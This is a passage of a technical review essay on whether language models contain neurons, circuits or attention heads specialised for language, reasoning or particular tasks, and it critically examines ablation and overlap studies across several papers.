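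Zeroing the language units (the top 1%) severely impaired all ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with a random 1% of its units zeroed, but it repeated the word "fool" when its language units were zeroed. Zeroing just 0.125% of the units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. But these results can't show that language is separate from reasoning because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues concede, a model that can't understand its input can't do any task posed in words.

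Localisers for reasoning have been much less successful. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard sums with easy ones to find multiple demand units, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find theory of mind units. They saw signs of specialisation in only three of ten models for multiple demand units and four of ten for theory of mind units. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. Zeroing the selected units reduced performance no more than zeroing random ones. On a mathematics benchmark, zeroing the least active units reduced performance the most, and zeroing units from the maths localiser hurt performance on false-belief tasks more than zeroing the theory of mind units did.

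This may be due to flaws in the localisers rather than in the hypothesis. The arithmetic localiser contrasts hard sums with easy ones, so it misses the neurons that both rely on, and the false-belief localiser had only ten stories of each kind.

### Are the language units just outliers?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that even the result for language may have little to do with language. A few units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model. A localiser that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select them, and zeroing them would do enormous damage. The random controls wouldn't reveal this problem, because a random 1% of the units has only a 1% chance of including any particular outlier.

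I think the objection is stronger against the ablation than against the selection. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 doesn't change its t-value, so an outlier is selected only if it responds reliably more to sentences than to non-words. But some outliers might do so, and a few could be enough to account for the damage.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering the concern that a localiser might always select outlier units. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, they used a similar localiser to find the 1% of units that best distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localiser on two separate portions of this data. If the localiser always selected outliers,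 it would have selected the same units both times. The two sets shared 1.03% of their units, compared with 1% expected by chance.

So the method doesn't pick outliers when there is no real difference. But sentences and non-words do differ, and the control can't rule out that some outliers respond to that difference. A direct test would remove the known outliers from the language set and repeat the ablation.

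### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues avoid much of this problem by scoring feedforward neurons with attribution patching instead of by activation alone. The scoring method can change the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found neurons that mattered more for Chinese than for English in all 17 models tested when it ranked neurons by gradient, but in only seven of nine when it ranked them by activation.

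The 46 tasks cover language (verb agreement, plurals of invented words, choosing between "any" and "some"), formal reasoning (sums in digits and in words, syllogisms, short Python programs), physical reasoning (whether an object floats or sinks) and social reasoning (how someone feels after losing a competition). Han and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They included a task for a model only if the model answered both versions correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

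For each task they took the top 0.1% of neurons and measured the overlap with every other task's set. They then ablated one task's neurons while the model did a different task, giving the neurons the values they would have on the altered version of that second task. Overlap averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The domains differed a good deal:

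| | Language | Formal | Physical | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap within the domain | 9.9% | 14.2% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| Overlap with other domains | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Points lost on other tasks in the domain | 20.4 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 |
| Points lost on other domains' tasks | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Points lost when other domains' neurons are ablated | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

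Language is the most separate domain in both directions. The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning. Disabling its neurons did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

In each of the six models, the overlap between tasks' neurons was at least 3.5 times as high within domains as across them. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four groups, with an agreement score of 0.78 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Most of the neurons for all four domains are in the same middle and late layers, though many language neurons are also in the early ones.

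### How much do the domains share?

The headline averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain ablations. Many of these tasks are very similar, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words. If each domain counts equally, the contrast remains large: the average loss within domains falls from 25.9 to 19.1 points, while the loss across domains stays at about 2.4.

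Tasks with low overlap still share some neurons. In Qwen2.5-32B, each task's set has 1,769 neurons. At that model's average overlaps, two tasks from different domains share about 90 neurons and two from the same domain share about 390, while two random sets would share about two. Since two tasks in the same domain differ in more than three-quarters of their top neurons, a domain looks more like a group of partly overlapping sets than a single module.

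Including more neurons makes the domains less distinct. In this table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B with each domain counted equally:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Chance overlap | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
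| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

At 5%, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them. The specialisation that Han and colleagues found is concentrated in the few neurons with the highest scores. Neurons further down the ranking still matter, as the growing losses show, but they are less specific to particular domains.

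### What the ablations can detect

A neuron that tracks grammar would usually have much the same value on both versions of a question, so the main ablation would barely change it. Performance on reasoning tasks would therefore drop only slightly, even if the model needed that neuron to read the question.

Zero and mean ablation don't have this flaw. In Qwen2.5-32B, applying them to the language neurons lowered scores in the other domains by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the top language neurons seem largely dispensable for reasoning. But these ablations also had much smaller effects than altered-input values when applied to a domain's own neurons. For physical reasoning, the loss was 14.9 points with altered-input values, 3.7 with zeros and 1.8 with averages. For social reasoning, it was 5.6, 1.5 and 1.9. These neurons carry information that can push the model towards one answer or the other,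 but the model can usually answer correctly without them.

In a larger ablation, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With the top 5% of language neurons zeroed, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. With the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew the wrong conclusions. The hypothesis predicts this double dissociation, but this is only a single example.

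Scoring neurons only at the last token before the answer probably makes the domains look more distinct than they are. Tasks in every domain require the model to process the question, and it does much of this at earlier tokens. At the last token, it is preparing its answer, and the type of answer differs between domains. Many formal tasks end in a number, while language tasks often end in one of two forms of a word. Neurons that help to write numbers could therefore link arithmetic to code even if the two kinds of reasoning had little else in common. Answer format can't explain everything, because the formal domain also includes syllogisms answered with "yes" or "no" and programs that return words.

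### Similar wording and shared templates

Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain the overlaps. To test this, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared vocabulary to comparing the meaning of whole sentences with a model called SBERT. Clustering the tasks by prompt similarity matched the four domains much less closely than clustering them by overlap, with agreement scores between 0.04 and 0.39 instead of 0.78.

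They also ran regressions that predicted the overlap between two tasks from prompt similarity and whether the tasks shared a domain. Sharing a domain still predicted higher overlap in every case, but its coefficient was only 0.14 when prompt similarity was measured with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain part of the higher overlap within domains. How much of that overlap to discount is debatable, since two questions about physics should be similar in meaning.

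These controls don't rule out an effect of prompt format. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, so 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks share it. Neurons that only recognise the template should score near zero, because it is the same in both versions of a question. But the model also has to choose between the two labels given in the examples, and neurons that help with that choice could score highly on all seven tasks, regardless of the physics.

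Three social tasks, like the seven physical tasks, put two solved examples before the question. If sharing this format increases overlap, these three should overlap more with the physical tasks than other social tasks do. Physical reasoning does have the highest overlap with other domains, which fits this prediction, but Han and colleagues don't report how the three tasks compare with other social tasks. Their regressions also don't include a term for sharing a template. Measures of word and sentence similarity may pick up some of the effect, but they aren't designed to separate format from content. Format is a serious concern because Zhou and colleagues found that changing it nearly halved the overlap between samples of the same content. The figures for physical reasoning are less secure than those for language until someone rewrites the tasks in matched formats.

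### The GPT-2 comparison

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can do most of the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. If the domains were an artefact of the datasets or the method, they should appear in this model too. Overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, but this came mostly from the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Han and colleagues conclude that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks.

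The comparison with GPT-2 small is some evidence that the result is not purely an artefact, but it is a weak control. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 feedforward neurons, so its top 0.1% is only about 37 neurons per task, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. On most reasoning tasks, it also preferred the same answer for both versions of a question, so there was little task behaviour for attribution patching to explain. The standardised effect was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, which is a smaller difference than the order of magnitude the paper describes. A large model partway through training would be a better comparison, since it would have as many neurons as the fully trained model but fewer abilities.

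### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna and colleagues had already studied a similar question about circuits and found a less clear-cut answer. They compared five formal tasks, such as verb agreement and naming the category a word belongs to, with five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box and recalling capital cities. They used five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit consists of connections between whole attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, and is just large enough to reproduce 85% of the model's performance.

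The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, so formal tasks overlapped only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks. The clearest groups were narrower than these two categories. Recalling a country's capital and recalling a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects overlapped by 0.27 on average.

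Hanna and colleagues tested whether formal and functional circuits overlap because all the tasks require processing English. The circuits for two tasks that don't, symbolic arithmetic and repeating random tokens, still overlapped with the formal circuits by 0.09 on average. The shared connections mostly ran between feedforward blocks throughout the model, and every circuit included every feedforward block. Excluding the connections common to all the circuits at least halved the size of each circuit but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

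Formal and functional tasks separated more clearly when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on another task. A circuit for one formal task recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and a circuit for one functional task recovered 14% on another functional task. Between formal and functional tasks, the median was 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the formal tasks in one group. The separation was clearer still when the circuits were built from components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs. Hanna and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not feedforward neurons. A circuit that recovers only 11% of performance is far from able to do the task, so the formal tasks are related but not interchangeable.

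### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Feedforward neurons at the last token | Connections between heads and feedforward blocks |
| Selection | Top 0.1%, helpful neurons only | Enough for 85% of performance, helpful and harmful |
| Models | 24 to 123 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 2 to 8 billion parameters, base |
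| Language tasks | 8, of which 5 test agreement | 5, of which 2 test agreement |
| Overlap between language tasks | 9.9% (mean) | 15% (median) |
| Overlap between language and other tasks | 1.0% (mean) | 11% (median) |

The last two rows show that the studies differ mainly in how much language tasks overlap with other tasks. That overlap is far lower in the study that found a language domain, while overlap among language tasks is no higher there.

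The number of units selected is probably an important reason. A circuit that has to reproduce 85% of the performance must include many weaker contributors, whereas the top 0.1% of neurons don't have to be able to perform the task on their own. When Han and colleagues kept 5% of the neurons, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found. The units are too different for the match to mean much by itself, but both results would follow if the strongest contributors were specialised and the weaker ones were mostly shared. That would also explain why the division is clearer when circuits are run on each other's tasks, because strong contributors affect performance more than weak ones, while overlap counts them equally.

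Analysing coarse units, such as connections between feedforward blocks, can also hide specialisation that is visible among neurons. If grammar and arithmetic use different neurons in the same two blocks, the connection between the blocks counts as shared even though the two tasks share no neurons there.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. Han and colleagues found no clear trend across models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and argue that the separation appears once a model can do the tasks. The smaller models in the other study could already do most of that study's tasks. Still, neither study tested models between 8 and 24 billion parameters, and no model appears in both.

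The choice of language tasks may matter more. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement is unusual in having its own units. Two tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this boy", "these boys") shared 69% of their selected units on average, and different types of agreement shared 15% to 23%. Agreement shared 6% to 8% with other grammatical phenomena, and tests of quantifiers shared 2% with each other. Five of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used test agreement, three of them between determiners and nouns, so their "language neurons" may largely be agreement neurons. Language tasks that covered more of grammar might share fewer neurons with each other.

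Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by running both sets of tasks on the same models and enlarging each task's set of feedforward neurons until it was enough to perform the task alone. Han and colleagues tested whether the top neurons affect other tasks in the domain, but not whether any set of them is enough to perform a task alone.

### How far does the comparison with the brain go?

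Han and colleagues see the separation as evidence that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. The transformers resemble the human brain in which tasks group together, but the resemblance is weaker among language tasks. The human language network responds about equally to grammar and word meaning, according to work that Hanna and colleagues review. In the transformers, two language tasks typically share less than a fifth of their top neurons, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no unit in the top 1% for all 67 of their grammatical phenomena.

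The formal reasoning neurons are also a poor match for the multiple demand network. That network becomes more active as almost any task gets harder, including spatial and verbal ones, so a close counterpart should also matter for difficult physical and social questions. Ablating the formal reasoning neurons lowered performance in the other domains by only 3.0 points.

Direct comparisons with brain data don't settle the question either. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that very small sets of their language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but at 1% of the units the advantage was not significant in either of their two datasets. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that disturbing units chosen by a localiser made models produce naming errors like those of people with aphasia. However,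 disturbing the same number of random units matched the overall patterns equally well.

Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think the case for a distinct language network in the brain relies too heavily on imaging, and others who reject the division between formal and functional language use. If the critics are right, having neurons that divide along these lines would make a transformer less like a brain.

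## Does a task use the same neurons every time, and are they its own?

The four-domain comparison added up each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples, so it can't show whether any one example depends on the highest-scoring neurons. Two arithmetic problems might use mostly the same neurons or mostly different ones. Li and Subramani tested this by finding a separate circuit for every example. Whole attention heads and feedforward blocks recurred across examples but mattered about equally for every task. Individual neurons were much more task-specific, but few recurred.

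### A circuit for each example

The five models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, plus Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the person who receives an object, finding an object's colour in a short passage, and answering science exam questions from two sets, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The colour and science tasks were multiple choice.

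Li and Subramani scored every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Li and Subramani then zeroed the task's circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
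|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (mean, in points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With mean ablation, the gaps for neurons widened to 36.1 and 30.7 points. Reuse of 3.9% is low but well above chance, because if each example's top 10% were chosen at random, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits.

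### Why whole components recur

Much of the high reuse comes from counting whole feedforward blocks as single units. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 feedforward blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. Under integrated gradients, nearly all of the 24 are feedforward blocks, presumably because a block adds up the contributions of thousands of neurons. Any two choices of 24 blocks out of 26 have at least 22 in common, so reuse above 90% is almost guaranteed, whatever the model is doing. For the same reason, the circuits for different tasks are nearly identical.

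In the Llama and Qwen models, heads make up a larger share of the circuits, but the overlap between tasks is still high. All six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share three heads and half of the feedforward blocks. One of these heads sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it is probably mostly idle. Another attends to the digits in sums and to the names when the model must name a recipient, so it may retrieve the items the question is about.

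Li and Subramani also ablated only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%. Some heads or blocks therefore seem to matter mainly for addition.

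### A small core and a changing remainder

The neuron circuits for different tasks vary greatly in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the set for ARC Challenge has only 173 of the model's 239,616 neurons, while the set for the colour task has 6,874. Ablating a task's own set removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating the other tasks' sets removed an average of 26% to 31%. Ablating the ARC Challenge set damaged its own task more than ablating the other sets did, even though those average about 2,600 neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference. It might for the colour task, whose set is several times larger than the others.

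A few recurring neurons can thus matter a lot even though they make up a tiny part of any one example's circuit. But they aren't exclusive to one task. The Jaccard index between unrelated tasks is usually near zero, but it understates overlap when one set is far larger than the other. On average, the sets for the other five tasks each contain 63 of the 173 ARC Challenge neurons. ARC Easy accounts for much of this, but even if its set contained all 173, the other four would still contain an average of about 35, or a fifth of the ARC Challenge set, compared with about two expected by chance.

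The remaining neurons change from example to example, partly because the examples differ. Reuse was highest for tasks whose prompts all follow one template, such as the colour task, and lowest for the science questions, which cover many topics. *CoreInfer* (Wang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect of topic in OPT-6.7B, where the most active neurons for news articles formed separate clusters for business, sport, world affairs and science. A question about friction and one about photosynthesis may therefore share little of the model's processing beyond choosing a letter.

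The recipient task shows most clearly that a model can perform a task without the neurons that recur across the task's examples. Ablating them left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied the task further in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top 10% of features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples. Some of the drop in probability may reflect more general damage to the model, because each example's own set was at least four times larger than the recurring one.

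A task can use neurons that other tasks don't, without using the same ones every time. A list of "addition neurons" would then contain the neurons used most often across sums, while much of the computation for a particular sum would happen in other neurons. This could also help explain why some pruned models recover quickly. Deleting the recurring neurons may stop a model from performing a task but leave intact most of the neurons it uses for individual examples.

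### Could the method be responsible?

Low reuse can occur even if the model computes each example the same way. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 neurons, many of which probably contribute very little, so small differences in score could move them in or out of the circuit. Redundancy could have the same effect. Yavuz found that two groups with no neurons in common could each change a model's answer, and an example's circuit might include one group or the other. Reuse was low at every circuit size, though, including the top 1%, so the weakest contributors aren't the only cause.

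The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method. Integrated gradients and RelP gave scores with an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their component circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Neurons overlapped by 0.16 between methods and by nearly zero between most tasks, so for them changing the task usually had the larger effect. Part of the disagreement between methods may arise because Li and Subramani took the RelP gradient on the altered input and the integrated gradient along the path between the original and altered inputs.

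Both methods show the same contrast between components and neurons, so that contrast is more credible than any particular list of neurons. The gap shrinks as the circuits grow. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%, it fell to 18.1 points under integrated gradients and 14.8 under RelP. Han and colleagues likewise found that domains became less distinct as they included more neurons.

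### Features, and changes during training

In Gemma 2 2B, using features instead of neurons as the unit of analysis didn't remove the conflict between consistency and specificity, except possibly for addition. Features were about as specific as neurons. Their average gap was 28.3% of a task's intact accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, although the average circuit had 226 features instead of 2,242 neurons. Average reuse was somewhat higher for features, at 17.3% compared with 9.4%, but most of that difference came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Without addition, the averages would be about 13% and 10%. Addition may have a fairly stable circuit that is hard to see among neurons.

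Li and Subramani also tracked the component circuits of OLMo-2-1B through its training on about four trillion tokens. This time they counted only components that appeared in at least 95% of a task's example circuits. Reuse was 44% to 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, before the model could do most of the tasks. It then fell to between 0% and 26%, depending on the task, for the rest of the main training run. A model early in training may process all inputs in much the same way, so high reuse alone doesn't show that it has learned a skill.

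A final stage of training on selected data raised accuracy on the colour task from 38% to 98% and reuse to between 30% and 33%. On the recipient task, reuse fell to 7%. Learning a task better can evidently make its circuit either more or less consistent.

These models have at most four billion parameters, and each task has a short answer. A larger model might have room for circuits that are both stable and separate, and tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or an essay, might give quite different results.

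### Setting the shared neurons aside

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* suggests that a small number of general-purpose neurons can hide specialised ones. The researchers compared three legal tasks, on Chinese, US and Swiss law, with medical exams, grade-school maths, physical common sense and translation. They scored neurons, including feedforward neurons and coordinates of the attention layers, by activation × gradient and zeroed the top 0.5% for each task.

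In two Qwen3 models, zeroing almost any task's set brought accuracy on nearly every task close to zero. The researchers then removed the neurons that were in all seven sets and zeroed only the rest:

| Model | Neurons in each task's set | In all seven sets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
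| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |

Zeroing a task's set of neurons, except for the 6% that all the sets shared, harmed mainly that task, even in the Qwen3 models. The general collapse in those models must therefore have depended on the shared neurons. These might be useful for every task, or they might be like the "critical neurons" that Pochinkov and Schoots suspected in Llama 2, whose loss disrupts the whole residual stream.

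This is good evidence that the sets contain neurons with specific effects, but it doesn't establish that those neurons serve only one task. The procedure removes a neuron only if it is in all seven sets, so a neuron in six sets remains. The researchers also chose the 0.5% cut-off because the specific effects were clearest there. At 1%, performance dropped to nearly zero on all tasks.

Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. The intact Gemma-4-E4B scored 0.8% on the common-sense questions, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11% intact, 23% without its own common-sense neurons and 39% without random ones. Both models probably failed to answer in a form the scoring could recognise. This weakens the evidence from two of the three models in which the effects were specific even before the researchers removed the shared neurons. The third, Gemma-3-12B,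 gives stronger evidence, because it scored 82% both intact and without random neurons, and 1% without its own common-sense neurons. But a score so far below guessing means that this model had also stopped giving valid answers without those neurons.

The neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped relatively strongly, and in the three models with specific effects, zeroing one legal task's neurons tended to harm performance on the other two. The researchers take this as a sign of legal neurons that work across countries. Format could also explain it, because all three tasks are multiple choice. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, which are multiple choice too.

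### Memorising and generalising

Neurons could also be specific to a problem-solving method that several tasks share. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks that allow either a memorised answer or a reasoned one. In one, the prompt states that Vicky is an eagle, Rose is an eagle and Rose is crimson, and the model must output Vicky's colour. It can infer "crimson" or repeat a colour that often appeared with Vicky's name in training. In the other, the model adds four numbers, but for ten particular pairs it has learned to output an arbitrary code instead of the sum.

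To compare the two behaviours on nearly identical inputs, they reordered the statements or the first two numbers until the model switched from one kind of answer to the other. They then found the coordinates that differed most reliably between the two cases and shifted them towards the other behaviour. These coordinates belong to the layer's output after the feedforward part, so they aren't feedforward neurons in the sense used here. The table shows how often this changed the behaviour of Llama 3.2 3B as intended:

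| Task tested | Direction of change | Using the task's own coordinates | Using the other task's coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inference | Memorised to reasoned | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Colour inference | Reasoned to memorised | 50.9% | 22.8% |
| Addition | Memorised to reasoned | 92.3% | 15.4% |
| Addition | Reasoned to memorised | 66.7% | 9.3% |

The coordinates from addition induced reasoned answers in colour inference as well as that task's own coordinates did, but the coordinates from colour inference worked poorly on addition. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may have a partly general signal for reasoning, which the addition task isolates better. The coordinates still worked after the team retrained the added weights with a different random seed, with success rates of 55% to 77%, so they aren't specific to one training run.

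The transfer results are less secure than the percentages suggest. The figures for inducing reasoned sums are multiples of 1/13, so they could come from as few as 13 test cases. Shifting random coordinates is also a poor control. It never produced either the memorised or the reasoned answer, which suggests that the random shifts broke the model. A fairer control would leave the model able to answer normally.

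### Is an overlap of 25% low?

In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) wanted to run language models on small devices by loading only the neurons a task needs. They ranked the feedforward neurons in each layer of Llama-3.2-3B by absolute activation during question answering, summarisation and translation, and selected the top 40% for each task. They report that these sets overlap by 24% to 26% between tasks, compared with 59% to 70% between samples of the same task, and conclude that each task activates its own neurons.

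They don't define "overlap", and the meaning of the result depends on the definition:

| Definition of overlap | Expected for two random 40% sets | For two identical sets |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons divided by neurons in either set (Jaccard) | 25% | 100% |
| Shared neurons divided by the size of one set | 40% | 100% |
| Shared neurons divided by all neurons in the layer | 16% | 40% |

*SelectInfer* most likely measures overlap with the Jaccard index, because it builds on *CoreInfer*, which divides the number of neurons two sets share by the total number of distinct neurons in them. If so, the overlap across tasks is what chance would produce, and a neuron in the top 40% for translation would be no more or less likely than any other to be in the top 40% for summarisation. Samples within each task would still overlap far more than chance, which would support some specialisation, but the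 tasks' sets wouldn't be more separate than chance would make them.

However, Kabakibo and colleagues also report an overlap of 68% to 72% across the same kinds of task, again for the top 40% of neurons, as evidence of a general-purpose core. This figure and the 24% to 26% can't both be right if they use the same sets and the same measure. If the higher figure is a share of each set, it corresponds to 27% to 29% of all the neurons in a layer, which is close to the lower figure. The two results might then describe nearly the same overlap with different denominators, and the tasks would share most of their active neurons. Without a definition of overlap, the 24% to 26% is not usable evidence for separate task neurons.

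Kabakibo and colleagues tested German-to-English translation in Llama-3.2-3B with 70% of the neurons loaded but only 40% in use. When they chose the 40% from activity on each prompt, the translation score (BLEU) was 1.7 out of 100. When they fixed three-quarters of that 40% in advance, based on activity on translation data, the score rose to 25.7, compared with 34.9 when the model used all the loaded neurons. So translation seems to have a fairly stable, though very large, set of useful neurons. A German prompt may also be a poor guide to the neurons needed for writing English. The researchers didn't test a set fixed for a different task, so the result doesn't show whether these neurons are specific to translation.

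### Two readings of sharing

When two tasks appear to depend on the same parts of a model, the analysis may have failed to separate them, perhaps because the parts are too coarse or polysemantic. The results support this reading, because dividing components into neurons separated the tasks better. It wouldn't have done so as well if all the sharing were real.

But the sharing may also be part of how models work. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations, such as retrieving information from the prompt, because they help a model handle new inputs. The head that attends to digits in one task and names in another would fit this idea. They also warn against inferring a common algorithm from common components, since even addition and science questions share many of them. To establish that the reuse is useful, researchers therefore have to show that the sharing helps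 the model perform the tasks.

Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, looked for such a benefit by training only the feedforward neurons that scored highest for certain tasks. As they increased the share of neurons they trained, the trained neurons overlapped more with those for tasks left out of training. Performance on some of those tasks also rose, for example when they trained on one set of classification tasks and tested on another. They conclude that overlap helps a model generalise, although not in every case.

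The evidence is only suggestive, because training more neurons increases both the overlap and the model's capacity to learn. A stronger test would train a fixed number of neurons and vary only how many of them also matter for the new task. Sharing neurons can also hurt performance. When Leng and Xiong trained three classification tasks together, performance on those tasks peaked when they trained 70% of the neurons and declined when they trained more. For three text-generation tasks, it peaked at 50%. When they trained each task separately, performance kept improving as they trained more neurons, so the decline probably came from the tasks requiring conflicting changes to the same weights.

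## Are attention neurons and attention heads tied to particular tasks?

Most of the evidence so far concerns feedforward neurons. The architecture doesn't determine what a single attention neuron represents, but whole heads don't have this problem. A few heads seem to matter mainly for one kind of task, but many of the best-understood ones do something that several tasks need, such as copying a word.

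### A head works the same in any basis

Take any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size, and replace a head's value matrix $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and its output matrix $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$. Then

$$z_i' = \sum_j A_{ij}\, R W_V x_j = R z_i$$

$$o_i' = W_O R^{-1} R z_i = W_O z_i = o_i$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ stay the same because they depend only on the query and key matrices. Almost every attention neuron in the head now has a different activation, but the head's output is the same on every input. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this as a lemma and concludes that the head's output can reveal only the product of the value and output matrices.

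Suppose a head has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) on code and (0, 1) on legal text. If $R$ rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the activations become (0.71, 0.71) on code and (−0.71, 0.71) on legal text. Ranking the neurons by mean absolute activation would identify the first as a code neuron in the original model but neither as one in the rotated model, although the two models behave identically.

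Attribution has the same weakness. The scores of a head's neurons add up to $\Delta z \cdot \nabla m$, the change in their activations times the gradient of the metric. This total doesn't depend on $R$, because

$$(R\,\Delta z)\cdot(R^{-\top}\nabla m) = \Delta z\cdot\nabla m$$

But the way the total divides among the neurons does depend on $R$. The head has a definite score, and its neurons don't.

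Feedforward neurons are different because rotating before the nonlinearity isn't equivalent to rotating after it. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. One can still reorder the neurons and rescale each of them, but not mix them.

Newer models allow somewhat less freedom in rewriting attention heads. Heads that share value vectors must also share the same $R$, according to *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026). Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B therefore allows eight separate choices of $R$ instead of 32. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes that rotary position encoding, which most recent models use to track word order, can also restrict how a head is rewritten. But this restriction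 applies only to queries and keys, so it doesn't give the value coordinates any fixed meaning.

### Could training favour particular coordinates?

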